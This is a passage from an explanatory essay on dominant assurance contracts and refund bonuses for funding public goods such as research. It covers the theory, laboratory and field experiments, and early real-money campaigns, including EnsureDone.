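Signing is no longer dominant, because a donor who expects all the others to sign would rather free ride. But if donors don't choose at random, the study still goes ahead in every equilibrium. If a campaign would otherwise fail, anyone who hasn't signed can gain at least $5 by signing, so no failing outcome is an equilibrium. The bonus removes all 968 of the plain contract's failing equilibria and leaves the ten in which exactly nine donors sign.

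That still doesn't settle who the tenth is. If nobody can arrange this in advance, the donors may choose at random whether to sign. In the equilibrium where all ten sign with the same probability, the bonus raises that probability from 50 percent to about 74 percent, and the study's chance of success from about 1 percent to about 21 percent. The organiser loses about $21 on average, because the campaign usually fails and several signers are then owed the bonus.

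Tabarrok set the random equilibrium aside, because an organiser who is free to choose the terms would require everybody to sign. Requiring everybody is reasonable for ten people who know each other, but among thousands somebody will always be ill, on holiday or uninterested, so the organiser has to accept a lower threshold.

Free riding disappears at any threshold if the organiser can exclude people who don't sign. Tabarrok's example is a bridge that only signers may cross. A non-signer then gets nothing in any row of the table, so signing is dominant again. A journal that stays behind its paywall when too few libraries renew relies partly on the same kind of exclusion, but nobody can be kept from using a finding once it is published.

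### When donors don't know each other's values

So far, we have assumed that everyone knows the study is worth $100 to each donor. Tabarrok thought it was fair to criticize the basic model for this assumption, and he also worked out what happens when people know only their own value and the overall distribution of values.

Suppose an organiser approaches *N* people and needs *K* of them to sign. Two probabilities matter to someone deciding whether to join:

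- *A* is the chance that the campaign succeeds if this person signs.
- *q* is the chance that this person is pivotal, meaning that exactly *K* − 1 of the others sign.

Without this person's signature, the campaign succeeds with probability *A* − *q*. If the project is worth *V* to them, signing is worth

*A*(*V* − *S*) + (1 − *A*)*F*

on average, and not signing is worth (*A* − *q*)*V*. Signing is the better choice when the first is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to

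*qV* ≥ *AS* − (1 − *A*)*F*

The left-hand side is the project's value to a signer multiplied by the chance that their signature decides whether it is funded. The right-hand side is what the signer pays on average, counting the bonus as a negative payment. Someone who values a study at $100 and has an 8 percent chance of deciding this will therefore agree to pay up to $8 on average.

The average payment is the same for every signer, so people sign if their value is above some cut-off, which Tabarrok calls *V*\*. Someone exactly at the cut-off is indifferent, so the average payment must equal *qV*\*.

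The organiser's expected income is this payment added up over everyone likely to sign. For each person, it is *V*\* multiplied by the chance that they sign and exactly *K* − 1 others do too. Every outcome with exactly *K* signatures gets counted *K* times in this sum, once for each signer, so

expected income = *V*\* × *K* × (chance that exactly *K* people sign)

Expected profit is this minus the project's cost multiplied by its chance of going ahead.

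People agree to the price only because they might be pivotal, so only the case of exactly *K* signers appears, even though the organiser collects money whenever *K* or more people sign. When the campaign would succeed or fail without them, signing doesn't affect whether they get the project, and they won't pay for it on average. Either the bonus they receive when the campaign fails has to balance the price they pay when it succeeds easily, or the price has to be low. Tabarrok explains that when exactly *K* people sign, each signer is in the position of someone buying a private good, because nobody can back out and still have the project.

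### Income grows with the square root of the group

Suppose each person's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1. If the project costs nothing, the organiser earns most with a threshold of about half the group and a cut-off of about 50 cents. On average, half the people sign, and the campaign succeeds about half the time. The formula gives an expected income of *N*/4 multiplied by the chance that exactly half the people sign.

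| People | Total value to them | Chance that exactly half sign | Expected income | Share of the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $50 | 8% | $2 | 4% |
| 1,000 | $500 | 2.5% | $6.30 | 1.3% |
| 10,000 | $5,000 | 0.8% | $20 | 0.4% |
| 1,000,000 | $500,000 | 0.08% | $200 | 0.04% |

Expected income in this case is about 0.2 × √*N* dollars, so the organiser needs four times as many people to double it. Tabarrok mistakenly says that expected profit is proportional to *N*/2. That would be right if the chance that exactly half the people sign stayed the same as the group grew, but that chance falls in inverse proportion to √*N*. The blogger jessicata pointed out the mistake in 2023 in *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, having first derived the square-root rule in a 2012 class paper.

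A test with 100 true-or-false questions and a pass mark of 50 works the same way. Someone guessing at random scores exactly 50 about 8 percent of the time, so any one question rarely decides whether they pass. A single question matters even less in a test with 10,000 questions.

An organiser who doesn't know how much each donor values a study needs far more donors to fund it. If values run from $0 to $100, the organiser needs more than 400 people to break even on an $800 study that goes ahead half the time. Together, those people value the study at more than $20,000. Ten donors could pay for it if the organiser knew that each valued it at $100, or $1,000 in total.

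The organiser's income depends heavily on how much values vary. Tabarrok also worked out an example with 100 people whose values follow a bell curve centred on 50 cents. In that case, the best threshold is all 100 people, with a cut-off of 24 cents. Tabarrok says that this curve has the same variance as the even spread from $0 to $1, but his results fit a much narrower curve, with a standard deviation of about 8 cents. He also puts the chance of success above 99 percent, while his formula gives about 90 percent.

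With those corrections, the example favours the contract. Expected income is about $22 out of a total value of $50, compared with $2 when values are evenly spread. Almost nobody values the project at less than 24 cents, so the organiser can ask everyone to sign, which makes each person very likely to be pivotal. Under the same bell curve, a contract that needs all 10,000 people to sign would still bring in about $1,300 out of $5,000.

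### A limit on any voluntary scheme

A better-designed contract can't solve the problem. In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) studied groups that must agree unanimously on a yes-or-no decision, where each member privately knows how much they would gain or lose. They proved that, if members' values are independent, the chance that the group makes a worthwhile decision falls to zero as the group grows. They also gave an example in which this happens even though everyone knows that saying yes would be worthwhile for the group as a whole.

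In a large group, each member can understate how much they value a project with almost no effect on whether it is funded. A voluntary scheme must therefore offer terms that even people who claim to care little will accept, and everyone else can get the same terms by making the same claim.

Xi and Xie (2021), in *Strength in Numbers*, point out that this result assumes the cost rises in proportion to the number of people. They contrast it with a 2003 result by Hellwig, in which the cost stays the same however many people benefit, and a large group can come close to the ideal outcome. In both cases, total payments grow with the square root of the group's size, which is too slow to keep up with a proportional cost but enough to exceed a fixed cost eventually.

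The contract with values from $0 to $1 illustrates both results. Suppose 100 people consider a project that costs $5, a tenth of what it is worth to them. With a cut-off of 50 cents and a threshold of 52 signatures, the organiser just breaks even, and the project goes ahead about 38 percent of the time. If the group grows to 1,000 and the cost to $50, the project is still worth ten times its cost, but to break even the organiser has to set the threshold so high that the chance of success falls below 1 percent. If the cost stays at $5 while the group grows to 10,000, the organiser can set the threshold slightly below half the group and still break even, and the project goes ahead about 95 percent of the time.

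Research is usually closer to the fixed-cost case, since a study of a protein costs the same whether a hundred laboratories use the result or ten thousand do. That makes the limit less discouraging than it first looks, but reaching more people also costs money. With values from $0 to $100, a contract offered to 10,000 people brings in about $2,000, or 20 cents per person approached, which is less than the cost of mailing a letter. In the Florida experiment, the centre similarly kept less money than the mailing cost.

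The limit does not apply when the organiser can exclude people who do not pay. According to Norman (2002), a large group can pay for a substantial amount of an excludable public good, and a simple fixed fee does almost as well as the best possible scheme. People must pay to use the good, so they cannot free ride. For research, this would mean charging a subscription for the results, which would limit their use, as Arrow said patents do.

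### Does the bonus raise more money?

Expected income depends only on the threshold and the cut-off, and the organiser can reach the same cut-off with many combinations of price and bonus. With 100 people, values from $0 to $1 and a threshold of 50, all three of these contracts have a cut-off of 50 cents.

| Price | Bonus | Average income if the campaign succeeds | Average bonus bill if it fails | Expected income |
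|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 cents | None | $3.70 | $0 | $2 |
| 14 cents | 10 cents | $7.60 | $4.60 | $2 |
| 43 cents | 50 cents | $23.20 | $22.80 | $2 |

A bigger bonus lets the organiser charge a higher price, and the two cancel out. Lattimer and Zubrickas (2023) proved this in general in *Refund bonuses and revenue equivalence*. For any plain assurance contract that people sign, there is a contract with a bonus that has the same threshold, signers and expected income. The result is a special case of a well-known theorem that auction formats earn the seller the same on average if they produce the same winners.

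The bonus raises more money only when the plain contract would have raised none because nobody expected anyone else to sign. Lattimer and Zubrickas concluded that bonuses are a practical fix for crowdfunding, since they solve this problem at no expected cost to the organiser.

That is correct on average, but an organiser may also care about risk. With the 50-cent bonus, the organiser gains or loses about $23 for an expected gain of $2. A research charity with little in reserve would do better with the ten-cent bonus, or even one cent, which in theory is enough to remove the bad equilibrium. Experiments would have to show whether real donors respond to one cent.

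A sponsor who wants the project to happen can instead offer a large bonus to raise the chance of success. *Assurance Contracts in Threshold Public Goods Provision with Incomplete Information* (An, Li and Liu, 2017) analyzes this approach. In its smallest example, two people share the cost of a public good. If the good is a $100 streetlight and each person values it at anything from $0 to $100, it gets built about 22 percent of the time when they can offer any amount and there is no bonus. If the sponsor promises $50 to anyone who offers at least $50 and doesn't get the light, the chance rises to 50 percent. The sponsor pays about $21 on average, compared with an average of $50 for buying the light outright half the time.

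This advantage disappears in large groups. An and colleagues considered a contract that everyone has to sign, with each person paying an equal share of the cost, and found that the chance of success approaches

bonus ÷ (price + bonus)

as the group grows. If the bonus equals the price, the project goes ahead half the time, and if it is twice the price, two-thirds of the time. Almost everybody signs, including people who think the project is nearly worthless, because they are betting on the bonus. If success became more likely than the formula says, these people would expect to lose money and drop out. If it became less likely, signing would be free money and more of them would come back.

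With 1,000 people, a price of $1 each and a bonus of $1 each, half of the campaigns succeed, and the sponsor pays nearly $1,000 in bonuses each time one fails. The sponsor therefore spends about $1,000 on bonuses for every project that goes ahead, which is what the project costs. This holds for any size of bonus, so the sponsor might as well pay for the project directly. Success is also no longer evidence that the project is worth doing. If the 1,000 people valued it at an average of 50 cents each, the project would be worth only $500, but half of the campaigns would still reach their $1,000 target.

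A bonus may also be useful when donors can't judge a project's quality. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2025), in *Signaling Quality*, argue that offering one can show donors that a project is good. An organiser who is confident of reaching the threshold expects to pay little, while one with a weak project would probably have to pay the bonus. This signal doesn't depend on donors being pivotal, so the square-root limit doesn't apply to it directly. But it works only if donors can tell good projects from bad ones well enough to let the bad ones fail, which the Glowing Plant's backers couldn't do.

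### When the organiser knows the minimum value

The square-root limit comes from uncertainty about whether any particular person will sign, and it disappears if everyone's value is certain to be above some known amount. *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* gives the example of people who each value a project at between $1 and $2. The organiser can charge each person $0.999 and require everyone to sign. Signing is dominant, as it is for the ten donors, because each person's value is above the price. A group of 10,000 would pay $9,990 towards a project worth about $15,000 to them, and the amount raised grows in proportion to the number of people.

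It is hard to get 10,000 signatures out of 10,000 people. Suppose each person has a 1 percent chance of missing the email. A contract that needs everyone will almost certainly fail, and lowering the threshold to 9,900 makes success about as likely as failure. But each signature then decides the outcome only about 4 percent of the time, so people who value the project at $1 won't pay more than 4 cents on average. Expected income falls from $9,990 to about $400. With 100 people and the same chance of missing the email, each signature decides the outcome about 37 percent of the time, and the organiser can expect about $37 of the $150 that the project is worth to them.

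The contract therefore suits groups small enough for the organiser to phone anyone who hasn't replied, with members for whom the project's minimum value is easy to establish. Forty laboratories that each pay $2,000 a year for a software licence would be a good example, because their invoices show that a free replacement that does the same job would save each of them at least $2,000 a year. Subscribe to Open publishers have similar evidence in last year's subscription payments. Such records rarely exist for basic research.

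Tabarrok noted that an organiser can also learn from a failed campaign who signed, and so whose value is above the cut-off. The organiser could then offer a new contract to those people only. Tabarrok left open how the prospect of a second attempt would affect the first. People might hold back to look like low-value donors, the same trick a pretend holdout can use against a plain contract.

*A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018) objects that the contract depends on the project's value jumping at exactly one funding level. It argues that if value rises smoothly with funding, even steeply, the result breaks down and the project can end up far short of the money it needs. For the ten donors, a study with $720 instead of $800 might enrol slightly fewer patients and be worth $95 to each donor instead of $100. A tenth donor who refuses to contribute would then save $80 and lose only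 $5 of the study's value.

The organiser can answer this by enforcing the threshold strictly and cancelling the study at $720, however useful it would be. The donors then face the same payoffs as before. But each of the nine signers would rather pay $80 for a study worth $95 to them than receive a $5 bonus, and the organiser would rather run the study than pay the bonuses. If the tenth donor expects them to drop the contract and go ahead, refusing is the better choice. A published rule that the organiser can't waive would help, as would a reputation for returning the money in the past.

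## Refund bonuses in the laboratory

A fundraiser who uses Tabarrok's contract has to decide how much each donor should pledge. *The provision point mechanism with refund bonuses* (Zubrickas, 2014) introduced a way to let donors choose for themselves. The fundraiser sets aside a bonus fund. If the campaign misses its threshold, the fundraiser refunds everyone and divides the bonus fund among the donors in proportion to their pledges.

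### Sharing a fixed fund

Suppose a project costs *C* and the bonus fund is *B*. Someone who values the project at *v* pledges *g*, and all the pledges add up to *G*. That person gains

- *v* − *g* if *G* is at least *C*
- (*g* ÷ *G*) × *B* if *G* is less than *C*

The ten donors' $800 study now has a bonus fund of $150. If pledges stop at $600, a donor who pledged $60 gets the $60 back plus a tenth of the fund, or $15. If that donor had pledged $70, the bonus would have been about $17. Every donor can gain by pledging a little more, so no total below $800 is an equilibrium. Donors also have no reason to go past $800, because the extra money buys nothing.

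The donors must also prefer the study to the bonus. At a total of exactly $800, a donor could sink the campaign by pledging one cent less, and would then collect about *gB*/*C*. They won't do this as long as *v* − *g* is at least *gB*/*C*, which means pledging no more than

*vC* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

The group can't settle on funding the project if everyone's limits add up to less than *C*, which happens when *B* is larger than the project's total value minus its cost. For the ten donors, that difference is $1,000 − $800 = $200. Cason and Zubrickas (2017) state the same condition in *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses*: if the fund is no larger than the project's net value, the group always pays for the project in equilibrium and the organiser never pays a bonus.

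The size of the bonus fund also affects how donors split the cost. Without a bonus, nine donors can pay $88.89 each while the tenth pays nothing. With a $150 fund, no donor will pledge more than about $84. Nine of them can then raise only $758, so the tenth has to pay at least $42. With a $200 fund, the only equilibrium is for all ten to pay $80. *The provision point mechanism with reward money*, an earlier working paper by Zubrickas (2013), showed that at one fund size everybody pays the same share of what the project is worth to them, which economists call paying Lindahl prices.

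This helps with a donor who values the study at only $70 and would refuse to pay $80. The total value is then $970 and the right fund is $170. The reluctant donor pays about $58 and the others about $82. The organiser has to know the total value, but not which donor is which. A $200 fund would now be too large, and at least one donor would rather collect the bonus than pay for the study.

Cason and Zubrickas tested refund bonuses in a laboratory game in which everyone pledged at the same time. They report that players responded to the bonus as the theory predicts, but made systematic errors of the kind expected from people who usually, but not always, pick the better option. Li, Liu and Swallow (2021), in *Assurance Contracts to Support Multi-Unit Threshold Public Goods in Environmental Markets*, judged these results to be only weak support for the bonus. They thought the bonus did better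 in the follow-up experiments, beginning in 2019, which let players pledge at any time before a deadline and choose between two projects.

### Two minutes to raise 300 points

*Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021) describes the most detailed of these experiments, run with students at Purdue University in Indiana. Each group of ten had two minutes to raise 300 points, worth two US cents each, for a project. The computer gave each player a private value for the project, drawn at random between 20 and 100 points. If the group reached 300, every player received their value, whether or not they had pledged.

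Players could pledge as often as they liked but couldn't take a pledge back, and everyone saw each pledge as it came in. Two projects with different bonus rules were always open at once, as on a crowdfunding site. Some projects offered only a refund, while others added a bonus of 20 percent of the amount pledged, either for all pledges or only for those made in the first minute.

| | Refund only | 20% bonus until the deadline | 20% bonus in the first minute only |
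|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigns | 170 | 220 | 230 |
| Reached 300 points | 43.5% | 60.5% | 67.0% |
| Average shortfall of failed campaigns | 86 points | 29 points | 50 points |
| Average total at halfway | 164 points | 165 points | 234 points |
| Average bonus bill, over all campaigns | None | 21 points | 13 points |

Both bonuses raised the success rate by more than chance would explain, but the difference between the two could easily be chance. The shortfalls fit the theory well. Without a bonus, failed campaigns usually fell far short of their targets, and 22 percent of their players pledged nothing. With either bonus, that share was about 8 percent.

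The early bonus cost 13 points per campaign on average and raised the chance of success by 23.5 percentage points. It therefore cost about 54 points for each additional project that reached its threshold, compared with about 126 points for the bonus that ran until the deadline. The project cost 300 points. Both bonuses were far better value than in the large-group case that An and colleagues worked out, where the bonuses cost a sponsor as much as buying the project.

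Cason and colleagues also asked whether a fundraiser could recover the cost of the bonuses by setting the threshold above the project's true cost. If the project cost 273 points, the fundraiser would earn an average of 16.4 points with the early bonus, 15.4 with no bonus and 3.1 with the bonus that ran to the deadline. The one-point difference between the early bonus and no bonus is too small to mean much. If the project cost 250 points, the fundraiser would earn 31.8 with the early bonus and 25.4 with no bonus. A research lab that asks for exactly its budget would have no surplus to pay for bonuses, so a sponsor would have to cover them.

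The size of the bonus mattered more than the theory suggests. In principle, a one-cent bonus is enough to remove the equilibria in which nobody pledges, but only 49 percent of campaigns reached the threshold with an early bonus of 10 percent. With a fixed bonus for anyone who pledged at least 30 points, 50 percent of campaigns reached it when the bonus was 3 points and 63 percent when it was 6.

### Why early pledges matter

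In theory, it shouldn't matter when people pledge. A player who pledges 30 points in the first second gets them back if the campaign fails, just like one who pledges them in the last second. Cason and colleagues proved that if players respond only to how much money is still missing and what the project is worth to them, the project has the same chance of success in every equilibrium where it can succeed, however the pledges build up.

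Yet the successful campaigns without a bonus had raised an average of 209 points by halfway, and the failed ones only 129. Cason and colleagues explain this by conditional cooperation. A slow start looks like free riding, so people who would have paid their share keep their money. When others had pledged little in the first minute, players were significantly less likely to pledge in the second. The explanation is plausible because a review they cite classed 62 percent of contributors in earlier games as conditional cooperators.

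The early bonus pays people to pledge early. Successful early-bonus campaigns still collected about 65 more points in the second minute, after the bonus had expired. But the early-bonus campaigns that failed had raised 198 points by halfway, almost as much as the no-bonus campaigns that succeeded. Perhaps players take an early total less seriously when they know that a bonus helped to produce it, or perhaps the bonus just raised the halfway total in groups that were never very keen to contribute.

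### Waiting until the last second

A refund bonus offered until the deadline gives people a reason to wait. A player who plans to pledge 30 points earns the same 6-point bonus if the campaign fails, whether they pledge now or at the last moment. But a player who waits may pay nothing, because the others may reach 300 points without them.

Cason and colleagues recorded when each campaign first got close enough to its target for a single player to gain by paying the rest. With the bonus that ran to the deadline, 94 percent of campaigns reached this point, but typically with only ten seconds left. With the early bonus, 89 percent did, typically with about a minute left. Players then only had to settle who would pay, but ten seconds gave them little time to do it. Reaching this point ten seconds sooner was associated with a success rate about 8 percent higher. Success also fell by roughly one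 percentage point per round under every rule, as players learned to hold back.

Computer scientists had predicted the problem. *Designing Refund Bonus Schemes for Provision Point Mechanism in Civic Crowdfunding* (Damle, Moti and colleagues, 2018) calls it a "race condition", in which everybody who can see the running total waits until the deadline and then competes for the bonus. A 2016 design avoids this in theory by giving each pledger securities that pay out if the project fails. Early pledgers get more securities for the same money. But the design is hard to explain to ordinary donors and expensive to run as a smart contract, a program that holds and pays out money on a blockchain.

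Damle and colleagues proposed simpler formulas. They proved that if the bonus rises with the size of the pledge and falls the later the pledge is made, each person will pledge on arrival and the group will reach its threshold. Their cheapest formula adds a small credit to each person's pledge when calculating the bonus, and the credit shrinks with each new pledger. Suppose the ten donors' organiser sets aside $100 for bonuses and credits the first pledger with an extra $20, the second with $10, and so on, halving each time. If nine people each pledge $80 and the campaign fails, the first gets a bonus of about $13.20 and the ninth about $10.50.

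Damle and colleagues tested their formulas with simulated players, which respond to a difference of $2.70. It is less clear whether people would. A bonus that stops at halfway is easier to understand, and Cason and colleagues have shown that it works with students.

Even a well-timed refund bonus gives no incentive to donors who are sure the project will succeed, because they never expect to collect it. Damle, Moti and colleagues (2019), in *Civic Crowdfunding for Agents with Negative Valuations and Agents with Asymmetric Beliefs*, point out that these donors may free ride whatever bonus is on offer. The paper proposes an extra reward based on what people say they expect, which the organiser would also have to pay.

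### Ten students who know what they want

The 2021 experiment made fundraising easier than it usually is. As in older laboratory games, the players knew exactly what the project was worth to them, whereas donors to research have to guess. The groups also had only ten players. In a group that small, each player must give a tenth of the target on average, so one pledge often decides the outcome, and the square-root limit on what large groups will pay hardly applies. Cason and colleagues cite an experiment in which groups of ten found it as hard to cooperate as groups of 40 or 100, but a real fundraising appeal may go to thousands of people.

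The players also faced the same kind of campaign 15 to 30 times in an hour, while donors to a research appeal might see a refund bonus once in their lives. Those donors would have no chance to learn the last-second trick, but they might also not believe the offer.

The most serious limitation is that every project was worth funding. The average project was worth 600 points to the group and cost 300, and even the least valuable was worth 469. Any increase in the number of funded projects therefore looked like an improvement. But a bonus might also help fund projects that ought to fail, and An and colleagues had shown in theory that a large one can. Cason and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and suggested testing whether bonuses help groups tell good projects from bad ones.

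Their newest experiment applies refund bonuses to property deals in which a buyer needs several owners to sell, for example to assemble neighbouring plots of land. Owners who agree to sell get a bonus if too few of the others agree. According to Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026), the bonuses also eased the holdout problem in such deals.

### Offering a bonus to show that a project is good

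In their 2025 paper on signalling, Cason and colleagues included both good and bad projects, and let the fundraisers, who knew which kind they had, decide whether to offer a bonus. The backers were investors hoping for a private return, and people who didn't invest got nothing from the project. The experiment therefore tests whether a bonus conveys information, not whether it reduces free riding.

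Each project needed $1 from each of two investors. A good project returned the dollar plus $3, and a bad one lost the dollar. An investor who stayed out earned a safe $1.50. Investors couldn't see a project's quality, but if it was bad, each had a one in four chance of receiving a private warning. For an investor who received no warning, the project was equally likely to be good or bad. Investing would earn that investor about $1.13 on average, even if the other investor also invested whenever they had no warning, so sensible investors would stay out and good projects would go unfunded.

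Suppose the fundraiser promises $1 to anyone who invests alone, and every investor without a warning backs any project with a bonus. A good project always succeeds, so its fundraiser never pays the bonus. A bad project attracts a lone investor 37.5 percent of the time, when exactly one of the two receives a warning, and its fundraiser then owes $1, so offering a bonus is less risky for a good project.

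The risk of having to pay the bonus isn't big enough to keep fundraisers with bad projects from offering it too. A fundraiser earns $2 if both investors join, which happens to bad projects 56 percent of the time in this example, so a fundraiser with a bad project would gain 75 cents on average by offering the bonus. If all of them did so, investors would learn nothing from the offer and would stop investing. In equilibrium, fundraisers with good projects always offer the bonus, those with bad projects offer it five times in nine, and investors without a warning back two-thirds of the projects that offer one. At those rates, offering a bonus gains a fundraiser nothing on average if the project is bad and 44 cents if it is good. An investor who sees a bonus and has no warning can put the chance that the project is good at 64 percent instead of 50.

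Cason and colleagues tested this with 168 Purdue students, who took turns as fundraisers and investors. A bonus makes investing more attractive even if it is unrelated to quality, so in some sessions the computer assigned bonuses at random for comparison.

| | Fundraisers chose whether to offer a bonus | Computer assigned bonuses at random |
|---|---|---|
| Good projects that succeeded | 45.9% | 17.5% |
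| Bad projects that succeeded | 12.7% | 13.5% |
| Investors without a warning who backed a project with a bonus | 79.1% | 59.4% |
| Investors without a warning who backed a project without one | 23.4% | 24.5% |

When fundraisers could choose whether to offer a bonus, good projects succeeded more than two and a half times as often, while bad projects succeeded no more often. Fundraisers offered a bonus on 70 percent of good projects and 31 percent of bad ones. This is good evidence that people can use a bonus to signal a project's quality and that others can understand the signal.

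Both fundraisers and investors made mistakes, though. Fundraisers with good projects earned $2.39 on average when they offered a bonus and $1.65 when they didn't, yet only about a quarter of players offered one nearly every time. Cason and colleagues see similar caution on Indiegogo, a crowdfunding site where most fundraisers choose to keep whatever they raise instead of committing to all-or-nothing funding. Investors trusted bonuses too much. When the computer assigned bonuses at random, a bonus was no sign of quality, but most investors who hadn't been warned still invested in projects that offered one and earned less than the safe return.

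The signal also depends entirely on the warnings, because a fundraiser who sincerely overrates a project would offer a bonus too. For a research project, backers who know the field would have to supply those warnings by not pledging.

### Paying farmers to leave the hay

Zhi Li, Pengfei Liu and Stephen Swallow became interested in refund bonuses through conservation. Bobolinks, songbirds whose numbers have fallen steeply, nest in hayfields in the north-eastern United States when farmers want to cut the hay. The birds need at least ten acres of uncut hay, so protecting them has a natural threshold, which is the amount needed to compensate a farmer for one field. Donors can also pay for more fields.

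In the laboratory version, groups of five to seven students pledged towards up to six units of a public good at once. Each unit cost 10 points per group member. The experimenters funded the units in order and stopped at the first one whose pledges fell short of its cost. Each player paid the same price for every funded unit, which was the amount they had pledged to the last funded one. The bonus was a fixed sum. With a bonus of 14, for example, anyone who had pledged at least 14 points to the unit that fell short received 14 points on top of the refund.

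| Unit | Average value ÷ cost | Success without a bonus | Highest success rate with a bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 80% | 95% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 53% | 77% |
| 3 | 1.6 | 13% | 45% |
| 4 | 1.4 | 1% | 13% |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0% | 5% |
| 6 | 1.0 | 0% | 0% |

The rates in the last column all come from versions with a bonus of 14. Li and colleagues found that the bonus helped most where a unit was clearly worth buying but groups often failed to buy it. It did little for unit 5, which was worth 1.2 times its cost. The ten donors' study used a similar ratio, 1.25.

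A bonus of 10 didn't significantly raise success on the first two units. An earlier manuscript, *Supporting Private Provision of Ecosystem Services through Contracts* (Li, Liu and Swallow, 2018), suggests this was because players treated the bonus as the normal amount to pledge. With a bonus of 10, 45 percent of pledges on the first three units were exactly 10, each person's equal share of the cost. If most people pledge exactly their share, one smaller pledge can leave the unit unfunded. With a bonus of 14, five pledges of 14 can cover the cost for a group of seven.

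These bonuses were expensive because they were as large as the pledges that earned them. Players came out ahead under all five bonus designs that Li and colleagues tried, but the organiser lost money in four. In *Assurance payments on the coordination of threshold public goods provision*, Li, Chen and Liu (2022) tested similar bonuses with a single unit and also found that funding succeeded more often. They attributed most of the remaining failures to players misjudging one another, even where success was the only equilibrium in theory.

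### Two thousand letters in Rhode Island

In April and May 2014, Li, Liu and Swallow tested their refund bonus on real donors. They sent 2,000 letters to households on two islands in Rhode Island, asking for help to pay for a ten-acre bobolink field, which would cost about $5,000 for the year. The letters suggested a gift of at least $40 or $60, and households had to send a cheque with their pledge. The researchers promised every household a refund if the appeal fell short, and promised some an additional bonus of $20 or $40 if they gave at least the suggested amount.

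Unlike the laboratory subjects, the donors in the field test weren't students and had to decide for themselves what a bobolink was worth. About a quarter of the letters never arrived. Sixty-six households gave a total of $4,377, and past donors to the same bird project supplied 42 percent of it.

Households offered a bonus were somewhat more likely to give, but the difference could have been chance. Significantly fewer people gave when the suggested gift was $60 instead of $40. The $20 bonus had no clear effect on gift size, and the $40 bonus reduced gifts by about $32 per donor.

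Li and colleagues think the large bonus gave people a reason to pledge the minimum. A household that pledges $40 and would get a $40 bonus if the appeal fails is better off with failure, unless the field is worth more than $80 to it. Pledging more than $40 would make failure less likely without increasing the bonus. Zubrickas's proportional bonus, by contrast, rises with the pledge.

The test had only about 13 donors for each of the five versions of the letter. Li and colleagues used a statistical model that separates the decision to give from the amount, because simpler comparisons showed no significant effects. The $32 drop is therefore a weak finding, although it has a sensible explanation. Few fundraisers would want to repeat the test on a larger scale, because they could owe large bonuses. In the worst case the researchers planned for, they would have owed $4,960, almost the price of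 the field.

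## Refund bonuses with real money

Li and colleagues offered their bonuses in Rhode Island as part of an experiment. From 2023, a few people used their own money to offer refund bonuses online to anyone who pledged. Yaseen Mowzer listed four early attempts in *The Economics of the Asteroid Deflection Problem (Dominant Assurance Contracts)* (2023) and launched a fifth in the same post. The fifth attempt funded a website, which hosted a sixth.

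| Campaign | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Book review | 10 people paying $20 each | Missed, with 9 people |
| Weekly dinners in Berkeley | $700 | Missed |
| Gifts to the Center for Election Science | Met | $300 from 20 people |
| Dark mode for the website Manifold | $2,500 in play money | Missed, but the site added dark mode anyway |
| A platform for refund bonuses | $629 | Met, with $2,172.67 |
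| A test of sulphur in the atmosphere | $1,000 | Missed |

### A book review and seven dinners

In January 2023, Arjun Panickssery offered in a blog post to review Steven Pinker's writing guide *The Sense of Style*. If at least ten people sent him $20 each by noon on 21 January, he would publish the review by the end of the month. If fewer did, he would send each of them $25. Nine people paid, so he lost $45.

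Nine out of ten is weaker evidence of demand than it seems, because the book itself cost only about $18, as Mowzer pointed out. Most of the nine paid after Marginal Revolution, the blog Tabarrok co-writes, mentioned the offer. Panickssery thought some of them were drawn by the novelty or were betting that the campaign would fail. He also noted that a book review was an odd test of a method for funding public goods, because he could have sent the review only to the people who paid.

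In July, Panickssery offered to host seven Monday dinners for the local effective altruism and rationalist communities if people sent at least $700 in ten days. If they sent less, he would return their money plus 25 percent, so he risked losing just under $175. The campaign missed its target. According to Mowzer, the payment links didn't work for the first few days, and nobody could see how much others had pledged. The most popular comment called the offer a scam, and the next asked whether it was illegal.

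The Center for Election Science campaign published some information about pledges, and its last three pledges came in the final half hour. The dark mode campaign had a different weakness. A website's threat to withhold a feature it is going to add anyway is as hard to believe as a large funder's threat to let a good research group close. A backer who expected the website to add dark mode regardless could collect the bonus if the campaign failed and still get the feature.

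### Mowzer's campaign

Mowzer thought refund bonuses were rare mainly because people who produce public goods had never heard of them. In late August 2023 he asked for $629 to spend a month building a website where anyone could offer refund bonuses. The campaign closed on 15 September with $2,172.67 from 57 backers.

Mowzer met the target on 2 September, the day Tabarrok wrote about the campaign in *Towards a Platform for Dominant Assurance Contracts* on Marginal Revolution. Tabarrok told readers who thought nobody would support the idea to pledge and "make some money". Mowzer had expected about 1,000 visitors, with 1 percent giving an average of $90. He got about 1,300, and more than 4 percent gave an average of $38.

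About 70 percent of the money came in after the campaign had succeeded. Those backers could no longer earn a bonus and didn't need protection against failure, so they must have had other reasons to give. Mowzer wrote that he wasn't sure what those reasons were. Because of the extra money, he decided to work for three months instead of one.

Mowzer had told readers that the project wouldn't happen if they didn't pay, unless he had set the price wrong. One reader called this "egregiously wrong", and the result supports this criticism. No backer gave more than $100, and the campaign would still have passed $629 without any one of them. Another reader, Yair Halberstadt, objected that the bonus doesn't stop free riding when a campaign can succeed without everyone contributing, and that it only helps people who want to contribute but fear that nobody else will.

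The backers were also funding an experiment with refund bonuses. The reader who disputed Mowzer's claim pledged $50 anyway, because even a small improvement to crowdfunding seemed worthwhile. The campaign shows that Tabarrok's readers and LessWrong users were willing to support a test of a mechanism they found interesting. A laboratory asking them to pay for a protein study could not rely on that interest.

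### EnsureDone and research

Mowzer launched the site, EnsureDone, on 28 November 2023 with three projects. One, which was close to research, came from Make Sunsets, a company that wants to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. It asked for $1,000 to test seeding the atmosphere with sulphur. The campaign failed and its backers earned a bonus, according to Marginal Revolution's *World’s First Dominant Assurance Contract Platform* (2024). It may have failed because few people wanted the test, or just because few people knew about the weeks-old website.

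Mowzer planned to spend the following months finding customers. He still lists EnsureDone as his platform on his LessWrong profile, but hasn't posted there about what happened to the other two projects.

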